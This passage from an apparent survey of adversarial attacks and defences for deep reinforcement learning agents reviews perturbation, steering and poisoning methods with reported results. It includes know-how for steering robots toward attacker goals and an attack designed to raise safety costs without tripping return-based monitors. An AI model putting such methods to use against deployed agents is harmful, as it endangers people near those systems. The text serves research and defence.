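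PA-AD, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits the attack into two parts. A learned "director" chooses the direction in which to push the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor" uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes them that way. The director does the long-term planning, but its search space is small because a game has far fewer actions than pixels. Finding the perturbation is then a one-step problem that gradient methods already handle well.

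In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran six attacks on agents that control simulated walking bodies. They trained the agents with PPO, a widely used algorithm, without any defence. Each figure is the average return over 50 episodes.

| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
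|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3081 | 4662 | 5048 | 5381 |
| Random noise | 2923 | 4628 | 4463 | 5329 |
| Greedy, lowers the victim's Q-value | 2035 | 4584 | 3281 | 4696 |
| Greedy, changes the action most (MAD) | 1763 | 4507 | 918 | 1768 |
| Greedy, with a separately learned Q-function (RS) | 756 | 1062 | 1049 | 1097 |
| Learned, SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1398 |
| Learned, PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3107 |

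On Walker2d, with the same victim and the same ε, the MAD attack reduces the return by about 3% and PA-AD reduces it by 93%. The gap is narrower on HalfCheetah, where MAD removes more than 80% of the return. Neither learned attacker is stronger in all four environments. Training an attacker can fail or stop at a mediocre solution, so a learned attack shows that the victim can be made to do at least this badly, but the true minimum W may be lower.

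Attackers can also learn which parts of an observation to perturb most. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe a wheeled robot that still reached its goal when they spread a perturbation over all its sensor readings, but ran into hazards when they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front. Their attacker, STAR, learns such a weighting and also learns to drive the victim into a wide range of states. Against two simulated four-legged robots, it cut the average reward by 33.9% and 45.4%, compared with 28.4% and 38.2% for the best of the gradient methods they tried. They did not compare it with SA-RL or PA-AD, so the experiment supports looking ahead but doesn't show how STAR compares with other attackers that do so.

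### Attacks on the whole action distribution

A robot's action is often a set of continuous numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, and its policy is a probability distribution over them. An attack that pushes the policy away from one sampled action may achieve little, because a neighbouring action will usually do nearly as well. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, instead push the whole distribution away from where it was. They measure the separation by the Bhattacharyya distance,

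−ln ∫ √(π(a|ŝ) π(a|s)) da,

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they overlap less. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres lie d apart, it equals d²/8σ². Moving the centre by one σ gives 0.125 and moving it by two gives 0.5.

With ε = 0.1, the attack lowered a simulated car's average reward over 1,000 episodes from 26.0 to 20.0 in the first of three navigation tasks, from 42.1 to 33.4 in the second and from 9.1 to 5.4 in the third. The reported drop was on average 18.67% larger than with the best earlier attack, but that average comes mostly from the third task, where the advantage was about 45%, against 7% and 5% in the other two. The closest rival, TPGD, also compares whole distributions but uses a different measure of distance, so the results support attacking distributions in general more than this particular measure. The method is still greedy, since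 it accounts only for the current step.

### Attacks that remember earlier perturbations

He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that even attackers trained on future rewards lose effectiveness because they choose each perturbation without considering the previous ones. Their attacker, AAT, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It generates each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and perturbations, using windows of three lengths. It also learns to estimate a perturbation's *advantage*, meaning how much more damage it does than the attacker would otherwise expect in that state, and tries to generate perturbations with the highest advantage.

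In theory, memory should not always help the attacker. In the attacker's decision process above, as in any finite Markov decision process, some optimal ν depends only on the current state. But that holds only if the state includes everything that affects what the victim does next. If the victim chooses its action from its last four images, its input still contains three earlier perturbations, which the attacker needs to know. Memory may also make a good attack easier to learn.

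An undefended DQN that scored 356 on Breakout without an attack scored 34 under the fast gradient sign method, 46 under PA-AD and 7 under AAT. When the attacker had no access to the victim and had to practise on a substitute agent, AAT reduced the score to 28, compared with 118 for the gradient method. The strategically timed attack reduced the same DQN's score to 58 when the attacker had full access, so it was less effective than the constant attack in this test.

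He and colleagues report that AAT outperformed reward-trained attackers by about 3% overall, though it was not the strongest in every comparison. AAT also needs recordings of a fairly effective attack to learn from. When they trained it on recordings in which a simpler attack had removed more than 80% of the return, it cut a Seaquest agent's score from 2,385 to 360. When they trained it on recordings of random attacks, the agent still scored 2,326.

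*World-model* agents such as DreamerV3 learn a model of how their environment behaves and act from a running internal summary of everything they have seen. Because of that summary, altering a single frame has a limited effect, and perturbations that point in a new direction at every frame partly cancel out. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed for these agents, which requires full access to the victim's network. The attack first computes 600 perturbations, each of which lowers the return that the victim's own value network predicts, and extracts the 32 directions that best account for them. It then searches only combinations of these 32 directions, instead of all 12,288 pixel values, and mixes each new combination with the previous one so that the perturbation changes slowly.

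The attack reduced a simulated walker's return from 952 to 704, and a Pong agent's score from 21 to 3. With random directions in place of the 32 directions, the walker lost only 7% of its return instead of 26%. It lost 5% when the attack used the victim's prediction of its next reward instead of its long-run value, which is more evidence that an attack's strength depends on the time horizon it uses. However, the attack needed large changes to the image. Each pixel could change by 24 brightness steps out of 255, about 94 times the ε = 0.001 that halved scores in the early Atari experiments, and Wang and colleagues say that a much smaller limit barely harmed the agent. World-model agents may be harder to disturb, but the image format and training differ too much from those in the early experiments to tell. Each result also comes from only five episodes.

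Some of their comparisons contradict the earlier table. In Pong, the greedy MAD attack lowered the score to 7, while PA-AD lowered it only to 17. On the walker, PA-AD changed the victim's action probabilities more than any other method, but CIVA reduced the victim's return more than PA-AD did.

### Defences in training

A designer can make a policy less sensitive to its input, train it under attack, or prove that no permitted attack changes its actions. The three approaches overlap in practice.

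*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the training loss. The version that Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their framework penalises

max over ŝ in B(s) of D_KL(π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ)),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. If no permitted observation changes the action probabilities much, an attacker has little to work with at any one step. Small changes still add up over an episode. If an attacker can cause a different action with a probability of only 1% at each step, then over 100 steps the chance of at least one changed action is 63%.

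*Adversarial training* aims to find the policy π that earns the most reward under the worst attack ν, or max_π min_ν J(π∘ν), where π∘ν is the policy acting on the attacker's false observations. An agent trained against a fixed attack learns to resist only that attack, so some designers alternate between training the attacker and training the agent, which lets the attacker adapt as the policy changes. Another method, WocaR, estimates the worst-case value directly, without a separate attacker.

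A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the action, or bring the return below some level. The linear paddle model described earlier has a simple certificate. Its score was −0.05, and a perturbation of size ε can shift the score by at most 0.5 × 4 × ε, so no attack with ε below 0.025 can make the paddle go up. For a neural network, interval bound propagation gives each input a range of ±ε and calculates, layer by layer, the range in which each output must lie. Suppose this yields Q-values of 0.55 to 0.65 for "up", 0.53 to 0.63 for "stay" and −0.75 to −0.65 for "down". An attacker might still change the agent's action from "up" to "stay", but cannot make it choose "down", the only mistake that would greatly reduce the return.

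If the bounds rule out any change of action during an episode, the attack cannot alter the return. But the bounds widen from layer to layer, and in a large network they often become too wide to prove anything. The RADIAL method therefore uses them during training to shape a policy for which they stay narrow. A certificate also covers only changes within its own budget, not changes of another kind, such as a tilted camera.

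### The price of robustness

Huan Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no policy that is best against its strongest attacker in every state. In a two-state example, "up" wins in state 1, "down" wins in state 2, and the attacker can show the agent the image of either state in both. A policy that always goes up is certain to win in state 1 and lose in state 2, and one that always goes down does the reverse. No policy can guarantee a win in both states, because the attacker can make them indistinguishable to the agent.

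Li and colleagues use a version of the framework that excludes such cases by allowing only perturbations that leave the optimal action unchanged. Under this restriction, an ordinary optimal policy is also optimally robust, so in principle an agent can become robust without losing return. In their experiments, however, when agents were trained against the strongest attacker, their return without any attack fell by 32% on Hopper, 56% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

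One proposed explanation is that training against the strongest attacker gets stuck at poor policies. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. The strongest attacker lowers the value of every fragile policy, including those that lie between robust ones, so training stops at a poor robust policy because the small steps towards a better one would first reduce the reward. Even in a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution.

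BARPO, the paper's own method, trains against a weaker attacker that tries to change the victim's action probabilities and ignores the return. The MAD attack has the same aim, and it reduced the undefended Walker2d agent's return by only 3%. Training against this weaker attacker worked better than training against the strongest one. The full method also includes some ordinary training. The table gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return under any of the six attacks.

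| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
| Regularisation (SA) | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| Bounds (RADIAL) | 3254 / 993 | 2531 / 426 | 4739 / 1327 | 4358 / 2364 |
| Worst-case value (WocaR) | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 | 4069 / 1830 |
| Strongest attacker | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
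| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Severe loss of normal performance occurs mainly in agents trained against the strongest attacker. Regularisation left the Ant agent's normal return almost unchanged and improved normal return on Hopper and Walker2d. The BARPO agents had the best worst-case return on all four bodies, but they still lost between a third and two-thirds of their return under the worst attack.

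The percentage of return an agent loses under attack can be a misleading measure of robustness. The Ant agent trained against the strongest attacker lost under 4%, but its return was only 1709 without an attack. The regularised Ant agent had a higher return even under its worst attack (2355), so a designer who chose between the two by percentage loss would pick the worse agent.

### Weak attacks make agents look robust

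A weak attack can make an agent look more robust than it is. Random noise and the two simplest greedy attacks reduced the undefended Walker2d agent's reward by at most 3%, so someone who tested only those might have declared it safe. The same happens with defended agents. He et al. attacked a Pong DQN that had undergone adversarial training. On a scale from −21 to 21, it scored 17.9 without an attack and 16.1 under the fast gradient sign method, so the defence seemed to work. But PA-AD lowered the score to −4.7, and AAT lowered it to −10.2.

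Different papers also use different budgets, victims and code, which makes their scores hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) addresses this with an open-source library that runs every combination of policy, attack and defence through the same procedure. It reports the average return over the worst episodes as well as over all episodes, which matters for a policy that usually drives well but occasionally crashes. The benchmark covers 192 combinations of attack and defence for agents trained with DQN, PPO and SAC in a lunar landing game and a highway driving simulator. All seven defences clean up the observation before the policy receives it, so none of them requires retraining.

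Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to stop. Feature squeezing, one of the seven defences tested, rounds every reading to one of 16 levels, which may be too coarse for landing a spacecraft even without an attack. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, did consistently well.

The benchmark's attacks limit what one can conclude from that. All three are gradient methods that treat each step separately, and the library passes them the observation and the policy but not the defence, so they don't account for it. Averaging three observations shrinks a perturbation that appears in only one of them to a third of its size, but leaves a perturbation that stays the same from frame to frame at full strength. An attack like CIVA, whose perturbations change slowly by design, would probably lose much less of its effect to smoothing than the attacks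 Mohan and colleagues used.

### Would an attacker control the sensors?

In nearly all of these experiments, the attacker can change the victim's input at every step, and in many the attacker also has access to the network's weights. Someone with that much access to a real robot could switch off its camera or send their own commands to its motors, which suggests that few real attackers would need these methods.

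Designers can use these attacks as stress tests, because a policy that survives the worst perturbation of size ε will survive any sensor noise of that size. But a policy that survives random noise may still fail under attack. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, random noise reduced one four-legged robot's reward by 1.5%, while STAR reduced it by 33.9% within the same perturbation budget. A large loss under attack is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would cope with a dusty lens.

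A more direct approach is to attack from outside the machine, by altering its physical surroundings. Huang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, but they did not test this. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar attack on a real robot under various conditions, using perturbations designed to be printed and to tolerate imprecise placement.

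The experiments show that such attacks are possible, but not that the simulated results carry over to physical robots. A printed pattern cannot change from step to step, so the attacker loses the timing and planning that made learned attackers much stronger. The pattern also fills only part of the robot's view, and its apparent size and brightness depend on where the robot stands. Success against one robot does not show how often the attack would work against others.

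The world-model experiments by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of what a fixed pattern can achieve. One method they compared adds the same perturbation to every frame. It reduced the walker's return by 23%, close to CIVA's 26%, but lowered the Pong agent's score of 21 by only 3 points, compared with 18 for CIVA. The pattern was applied digitally to the whole image, so a printed one would probably have less effect. Attackers who cannot tamper with the sensors have other options, such as changing the scene or playing against the victim.

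## Steering a trained agent towards a chosen state, behaviour or safety violation

Many attackers want an agent to do something specific. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that carries goods from a seaport to a sorting centre. A thief wants the vehicle to deliver the goods to another address, and gains little by making it crash.

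Such a goal can be written as a second reward function, Rᴬ, which pays the attacker when the victim does what the attacker wants. The state-adversarial decision process needs only one change. If V(s) is the most that the attacker can expect to earn from state s, then

V(s) = max over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) [Rᴬ(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

Setting Rᴬ = −R gives the strongest attack on the return, so the same mathematics covers both aims. Steering is usually harder because far fewer paths achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose each perturbation independently has a 0.9 probability of making the victim take the action the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one mistake in 20 steps to make the victim lose is almost certain to succeed, but one who needs all 20 actions to be right succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

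The victim's network also limits which routes an attacker can use. The bounds computed earlier for a Pong agent show that an attacker can change "up" to "stay" but never to "down". An attacker whose route needs "down" in that state must find another route, which may not exist.

### Planning a route to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues introduced the *enchanting attack* in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the paper that also contains the strategically timed attack. It tries to bring the agent from its present state to a target state after H steps, and repeats the same cycle at every step:

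1. **Predict.** A video-prediction network estimates which image of the game a given sequence of H actions would lead to.
2. **Plan.** The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final images are closest to the target. New samples then favour the actions that were common among those 400. After the last of five rounds, the sequence that ends closest to the target becomes the plan.
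3. **Induce.** The attacker perturbs the current observation so that the victim takes the first action of the plan.
4. **Replan.** The attacker observes where the game has gone and starts again from there.

With six actions and H = 40, there are about 1.3 × 10³¹ possible action sequences. The search samples 10,000, so it seldom finds the best plan. Replanning partly makes up for this because, if a perturbation fails and the victim takes a different action, the next plan starts from the resulting state. The prediction network needs no information about the victim, but the attacker needs the victim's weights to compute the perturbations.

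Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. To choose a target, they saved the game, took H random actions, recorded the resulting image and restored the saved game. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final image was within a fixed distance of the target image. The success rate exceeded 70% only when H was below 40, and only in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. In Seaquest and Chopper Command, several enemies move at random, and the network predicted future images less accurately. Replanning can correct for earlier errors, but it doesn't make the enemies' future random movements predictable.

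The test may also be easier than a real attack, because random play had already reached every target once, and it rarely ends in the unusual, dangerous states an attacker would want. Distance between images is also a crude measure, because two Pong images can be nearly identical even when the ball, which covers only a few pixels, is in different places.

### Giving the victim a different reward

A reward can describe goals that a single target image cannot, such as doing something as often as possible. Tretschk and colleagues train a network g, with weights θ, that reads the victim's input x and outputs a perturbation. They attach it to the victim's DQN and treat the pair,

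Q(x + g(x)),

as one new DQN that has to learn the reward Rᴬ. Ordinary Q-learning then adjusts θ while the victim's own weights stay fixed. The attacker needs no prediction network or separate planner, because g learns from experience which perturbations lead to reward later.

The victims were eight Pong agents, three released by OpenAI and five trained for the experiment. The attacker received a reward of 1 whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the opponent returned it. Without an attack, the victims hit this target about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it far more often, at about the same rate as agents trained from scratch to do so. However, this goal is fairly close to normal play, since an agent has to return the ball before it can aim it. The experiment does not show that the method would work for a goal that requires skills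 the victim has never used.

Tretschk and colleagues compared this with a two-part attack, in which a separate DQN trained for the attacker's reward chose each action and FGSM tried to make the victim take it. In agents they trained themselves, FGSM induced the chosen action 86–95% of the time, and the two-part attack earned about as much as g. In OpenAI's agents, which had trained for longer, FGSM succeeded only 49–61% of the time, and the two-part attack earned much less than g. The separate DQN may choose actions that FGSM cannot induce, whereas g is rewarded only for what the victim actually does.

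The attack requires considerable access. The attacker needs the victim's gradients and a copy of the environment to train g, and must retrain it if the victim's weights change. At deployment, the attacker only has to run g, but must be able to alter all four images in the victim's input, including three that the victim has already received. The standard budget in these tests, if spread evenly, would change each pixel by about four brightness steps out of 255. Tretschk and colleagues describe the perturbations as visible but unlikely to trouble a human player.

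### Making the victim imitate another policy

If the attacker already has an agent that behaves in the desired way, the victim can be made to copy it. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019), in *CopyCAT*, do this with a small set of fixed patterns, one for each action. The pattern δₐ should make the victim take action a whatever the image shows. To find it, the attacker maximises

E[log π(a | oₜ + δₐ, earlier observations)], with every pixel of δₐ below ε,

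averaged over 10,000 observations recorded while the victim played, with a penalty that keeps the pattern faint. During the attack, the target policy πᵀ looks at the game and chooses an action, and the attacker adds the corresponding pattern to the newest image. The victim becomes something like a remote-controlled player. No gradients have to be computed while the game runs.

The attacker must be able to read the victim's weights but doesn't need to write to its memory, because the method leaves the three earlier images unchanged. Hussenot and colleagues consider this more realistic than attacks that rewrite the victim's whole input. The attacker must still intercept every new image and run their own competent agent alongside the victim.

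They attacked DQN agents in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid, with the higher-scoring Rainbow as the target policy, so a rising score would show that the victim was playing like Rainbow. When each pixel could change by at most about ten brightness steps, the victims took the target's action more than 99% of the time and reached Rainbow's average score in all three games. A version of FGSM limited to the newest image got the victim to take the target's action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders, and it never reached Rainbow's score in any game.

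As with stolen copies of a policy, agreement on most actions does not guarantee similar performance. In one setting, CopyCAT induced 85% of the intended actions, but the victim's score stayed below Rainbow's. At that rate, the chance of inducing ten intended actions in a row is about 20%, compared with about 90% at a rate of 99%. The target policy can adapt to some deviations without harm, but others can fall on decisive steps.

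A successful attack takes the victim into situations missing from recordings of its normal play, where the patterns might fail. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, therefore also trained the patterns on recordings of the target policy, and matched over 95% of actions. The later version used only the victim's recordings and did better, so the extra recordings were evidently not necessary. The comparison doesn't show that they were harmful, because the later version also changed other parts of the method.

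Hussenot and colleagues also made a DQN with random weights play like Rainbow. The victim had no skill, so the skill must have come from the target policy. FGSM worked at least as well as CopyCAT on these untrained networks, which suggests that training makes a network harder to steer.

The attack was weaker without access to the victim's weights. In a preliminary test on Air Raid, the attacker had four other DQNs trained with the same algorithm and could query the victim. For each action, the attacker computed 100 candidate patterns on the four substitutes and kept the one that worked best on the victim. Transfer is harder for steering than for causing errors, because the perturbation has to push a different network towards one particular action, not just away from the action it would otherwise choose.

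### Learning a behaviour from preferences

Some behaviours are easy to recognise but hard to specify as a reward or demonstrate with a finished policy. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, let the attacker describe the goal by comparing pairs of short recordings. A reward model r̂ learns to predict which recording, σ⁰ or σ¹, the attacker prefers:

P(σ⁰ preferred) = exp r̂(σ⁰) / (exp r̂(σ⁰) + exp r̂(σ¹)),

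where r̂(σ) is the model's total reward for a recording. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the attacker prefers the first.

RAT uses these learned rewards to train an *intention policy*, πᴵ, which controls the robot directly and shows what the attacker wants in each state. A second network, the adversary, learns to perturb the victim's observations so that the victim acts in the same way. It minimises

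E[h(s) · D_KL(π(·|ŝ) ‖ πᴵ(·|s))],

the distance between the victim's action probabilities under attack and those of the intention policy. The weight h(s), which a third network learns, directs the training towards the states that matter most for the attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's own reward, but training the adversary this way requires gradients through the victim's network.

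Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms trained for eight tasks with doors, windows, drawers and taps. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm bring an object to within 5 cm of a different location. In the other, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing a window it had learned to open. They compared RAT with versions of SA-RL and PA-AD adapted to increase the attacker's reward instead of lowering the victim's return. That reward was either learned from preferences or the true reward for the target behaviour. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

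| Attack | Reward for the attacker | Different location | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0% | 1% |
| PA-AD | Learned | 1% | 26% |
| PA-AD | True | 1% | 23% |
| SA-RL | Learned | 13% | 14% |
| SA-RL | True | 63% | 24% |
| RAT | Learned | 85% | 91% |

PA-AD was among the strongest methods for lowering the return of walking robots, but it almost never moved an object to the chosen location, even when it used the true reward. An attack that does well at one goal may therefore be a poor test of an agent's robustness to attacks with another goal. SA-RL with the true reward did beat RAT on two of the eight location tasks, and RAT's results on one of these varied widely, with a mean of 72.5% and a standard deviation of 40 points.

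The intention policy accounts for most of RAT's advantage. When Bai and colleagues removed it, success rates on four tasks fell from 81–99% to 0–22%. Removing the weights h(s) lowered success by about 8 and 11 percentage points on two drawer tasks, but slightly raised it on one of the two tap tasks. An attacker that can act only through the victim may rarely see the desired behaviour, and so has little to learn from. The intention policy avoids this problem because it controls the arm directly.

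In the experiments with robot arms, a program that always gave the correct answer supplied the preferences instead of people. It made 9,000 comparisons per task in the first set of tests and between 1,000 and 7,000 in the second. People would take much longer and sometimes contradict themselves, so the results show that RAT can learn from comparisons but not how well it would work with human ones. In other demonstrations, the attack made a simulated cheetah run backwards and a two-legged walker balance on one foot. Both victims were Decision Transformers, agents that learn offline by treating recorded experience as a sequence to continue.

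### Changing the actions directly

An attacker who can alter the commands that a victim policy sends to its motors doesn't have to deceive the policy. If they can replace every command, they only have to plan which actions will achieve their goal. With a limited budget, they can only add a disturbance δₜ to the victim's action aₜ, so the environment receives aₜ + δₜ. The victim still sees the true state and will often correct the error.

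Suppose a car keeps to the centre of its lane by moving sideways by −0.5y at each step, where y is its distance in metres to the right of the centre. An attacker who wants the car 2 metres to the right adds 0.2 metres of rightward movement to every command. The car drifts right only until its own correction cancels the added movement, at y = 0.4. To hold it at 2 metres, the attacker would need to add a full metre per step. If the attacker instead shifts the car's reported position 2 metres to the left, the car will steer itself to y = 2 without the attacker altering its commands.

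A limit on the victim's corrections can change this result. If the car can correct by at most 0.3 metres per step and the attacker pushes it 0.4 metres to the right, the car moves at least 0.1 metres to the right at every step, whatever its policy. Cleaning up the observations would not help, because they are already correct. A designer would have to compare the commands with the car's actual movement, or make sure that the policy has more control over the motors than an attacker could gain.

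*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) reviews attacks on teams of agents, including SAJA and AMI. SAJA perturbs observations and actions together, while AMI takes control of one agent and uses its influence on the others to provoke harmful responses. Both mainly aim to reduce the team's reward, so they show that an attacker can exploit actions, but not how precisely the attacker could use them to steer agents.

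### Raising the safety cost while preserving the return

A single reward can hide a trade-off between getting a job done and doing it safely. *Safe reinforcement learning* separates the two. Besides the reward R, the environment has a cost C(s, a), which might count collisions or time spent too close to people. The designer looks for the policy that solves

max J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c,

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected sum of costs and c is the highest acceptable cost. Many training methods turn the limit into a penalty and raise the penalty while the policy exceeds the limit.

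An attacker can aim for the cost alone. In the formulation of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker's rule ν solves

max J_C(π∘ν) subject to J_R(π∘ν) ≥ J_R(π) − η,

together with a limit on the size of the perturbations. The constant η is the loss of return that the operator would tolerate before investigating. A monitor that raises an alarm when the average return falls by more than η will never detect an attack that satisfies this constraint.

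An attack that causes safety violations may even improve the return, because a safety limit often forces a policy to give up some reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a crowd, with reward 10 and cost 5, or a detour with reward 8 and cost 0. If the average cost must not exceed 1, the best policy takes the shortcut 20% of the time and has an average return of 8.4. An attacker who makes the robot take the shortcut every time raises the average cost from 1 to 5 and the return from 8.4 to 10. An operator who looks only at the return would conclude that the robot had improved.

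Zhu and colleagues describe two attacks from earlier work on single agents. Both use a critic, a network that estimates future reward or cost. *Max-Cost* alters the agent's observations to steer it towards actions with the highest predicted cost, and *Max-Reward* steers it towards those with the highest predicted reward. Max-Reward can do harm when a safety limit holds the policy back, because it can undo that restraint. According to Zhu and colleagues, both attacks made single agents less safe without lowering their return, and the trade-off between reward and safety explains how return and safety violations could rise together.

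In a team, the agents that the attacker has not compromised may compensate for the others, for example by braking when a neighbouring car swerves. The attack that Zhu and colleagues propose, MinMax, allows for this. It first looks for actions for the compromised agents that would do well on a critic's estimate even after the other agents had made their best small correction,

max over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v),

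where a_M are the actions of the compromised agents, a_U those of the others and v the correction. It then computes perturbations that bring the compromised agents' outputs close to the chosen actions. One version, MinMax-C, uses the cost critic, and the other, MinMax-R, uses the reward critic. The attacker needs the policies, the critics and the state of the whole environment.

The researchers tested the attack on simulated walking and driving, and on a task in which six agents jointly control robot hands. The table shows results for the hand task with three randomly chosen agents compromised. Each cell gives the average return, followed by the cost.

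| Training method | No attack | Random noise | Max-Cost | MinMax-R | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 / 66.1 | 497.4 / 128.8 | 528.0 / 122.6 | 567.2 / 122.5 | 537.6 / 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 / 0.0 | 597.4 / 0.0 | 623.5 / 18.6 | 653.1 / 12.9 | 626.6 / 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 / 7.2 | 609.7 / 8.1 | 630.0 / 20.8 | 660.5 / 23.6 | 634.9 / 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 / 26.9 | 501.9 / 46.9 | 546.8 / 42.2 | 586.4 / 50.1 | 552.4 / 46.8 |

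Both versions of MinMax raised the cost and the return for all four training methods. With MAPPO-Lag, agents that had incurred no cost became unsafe while their return rose slightly. Against MACPO, random noise raised the cost almost as much as MinMax-C did but also lowered the return, so the main advantage of MinMax-C there was that it was harder to notice.

The results support the existence of such attacks more strongly than they support MinMax being the best of them. Its advantage over Max-Cost is often small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the cost for MAPPO-Lag was 21.4 ± 9.6 under MinMax and 18.6 ± 9.3 under Max-Cost. MinMax also took about 0.6 seconds to compute per step, which is too slow for many robots, whereas CopyCAT only has to choose an action and add a stored pattern.

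Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost. For an attack lasting one step, the bound grows with m²ε, where m is the number of compromised agents, so doubling m quadruples it and doubling ε doubles it. The actual extra cost can be lower than the bound. In the experiments, compromising more agents generally raised the cost, but a larger ε did not always do so, and attacks on two or three agents were most effective at about ε = 0.06.

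### Defences against steering

A defence against lost return may also prevent steering, depending on how it works. A policy whose return stays above 90 under every permitted attack is safe from any goal that would bring the return below 90, but that guarantee does not protect it from a goal that leaves the return at 95, such as making the agent pass dangerously close to someone during a delivery. Adversarial training that rewards an agent only for keeping its return high gives the agent no reason to avoid such behaviour, and may encourage it if the dangerous route earns a higher return.

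Defences that keep the agent's actions stable, such as regularisation and certificates, are more general because they do not depend on the attacker's goal. If they stabilise the actions only partly, they still give some protection, but it weakens as the attacker gets more time. For example, if perturbations can shift at most 1% of the policy's probability between actions in any state, then over 40 steps they can raise the chance of reaching any given target state by at most 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percentage points.

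Bai and colleagues built two defences against targeted attacks. RAT-ATLA alternates between training the agent and training a RAT attacker. RAT-WocaR adapts WocaR to train the agent to keep the estimated reward of the attacker's intended behaviour as low as possible. They compared both defences with ATLA-PPO and PA-ATLA, which train agents against SA-RL and PA-AD, attackers that lower the agent's return. The table gives the agents' average reward under a RAT attack.

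| Training | Lock door | Unlock door | Open tap | Close tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA-PPO | 469 | 393 | 610 | 1362 |
| PA-ATLA | 491 | 398 | 438 | 661 |
| RAT-ATLA | 874 | 477 | 442 | 1048 |
| RAT-WocaR | 774 | 525 | 1223 | 1369 |

One of the two targeted defences had the highest reward on every task, but ATLA-PPO did nearly as well as RAT-WocaR at closing the tap and better than RAT-ATLA on both tap tasks. Training against attacks that minimise return seems to help in some cases, though not reliably. Reward is also the wrong measure here, because an agent can keep much of its reward and still do what the attacker wants. The table doesn't show how often the attacker succeeded. Across the four tasks and four kinds of training, RAT lowered the reward more than both SA-RL and PA-AD in only 5 of 16 cases, which is unsurprising because RAT isn't designed to minimise reward.

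For safety violations, Zhu and colleagues suggest monitoring the cost as well as the return, and checking whether the observed cost differs from the cost that the agent's critic predicts. They did not test this. It would work only if the operator measures the cost with sensors that the attacker can't alter. If a car judges its distance from pedestrians with a camera that the attacker has tampered with, the recorded cost may stay low while the real cost rises.

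Hussenot and colleagues point out that detecting the attack is also not enough, because an agent often has to keep acting afterwards. A classifier can reject a suspicious image, but a car on a motorway still needs a steering command. It would need another way to drive to safety without the compromised input.

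## Making an agent learn a bad policy

Poisoning corrupts the agent's policy, so the damage persists after the attack ends. The bad behaviour may appear all the time or, with a backdoor, only when a trigger is present. An attacker who instead steers a trained agent has to keep tampering, because the agent behaves normally again once the tampering stops.

A poisoning attacker may want the agent to learn any low-reward policy, or a particular target policy πᵀ. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between three actions, A, B and C, which give rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 and always return it to the same state. If an attacker makes A's reward appear to be 0.5, the agent learns to take B and loses 0.4 per step. To make the agent prefer C by the same margin of 0.1, the attacker has to reduce the apparent rewards of both A and B to 0.1. The total change to the apparent rewards rises from 0.5 to 1.4,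 and the agent loses 0.8 per step.

Preventing an agent from learning the best policy takes less effort here, but the agent may still learn the second-best one. An attacker who wants to do serious damage without choosing which policy the agent learns aims for high *regret*, which here means the return the agent loses by following the policy it learned instead of the best one.

### The smallest change that teaches a target policy

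An attacker with a target policy looks for poisoned rewards R̂ and transition probabilities P̂ that

minimise cost(R̂, P̂) subject to Q̂(s, πᵀ(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a ≠ πᵀ(s).

The cost measures how far R̂ and P̂ lie from the true R and P. Q̂ is the Q-function of πᵀ in the poisoned environment:

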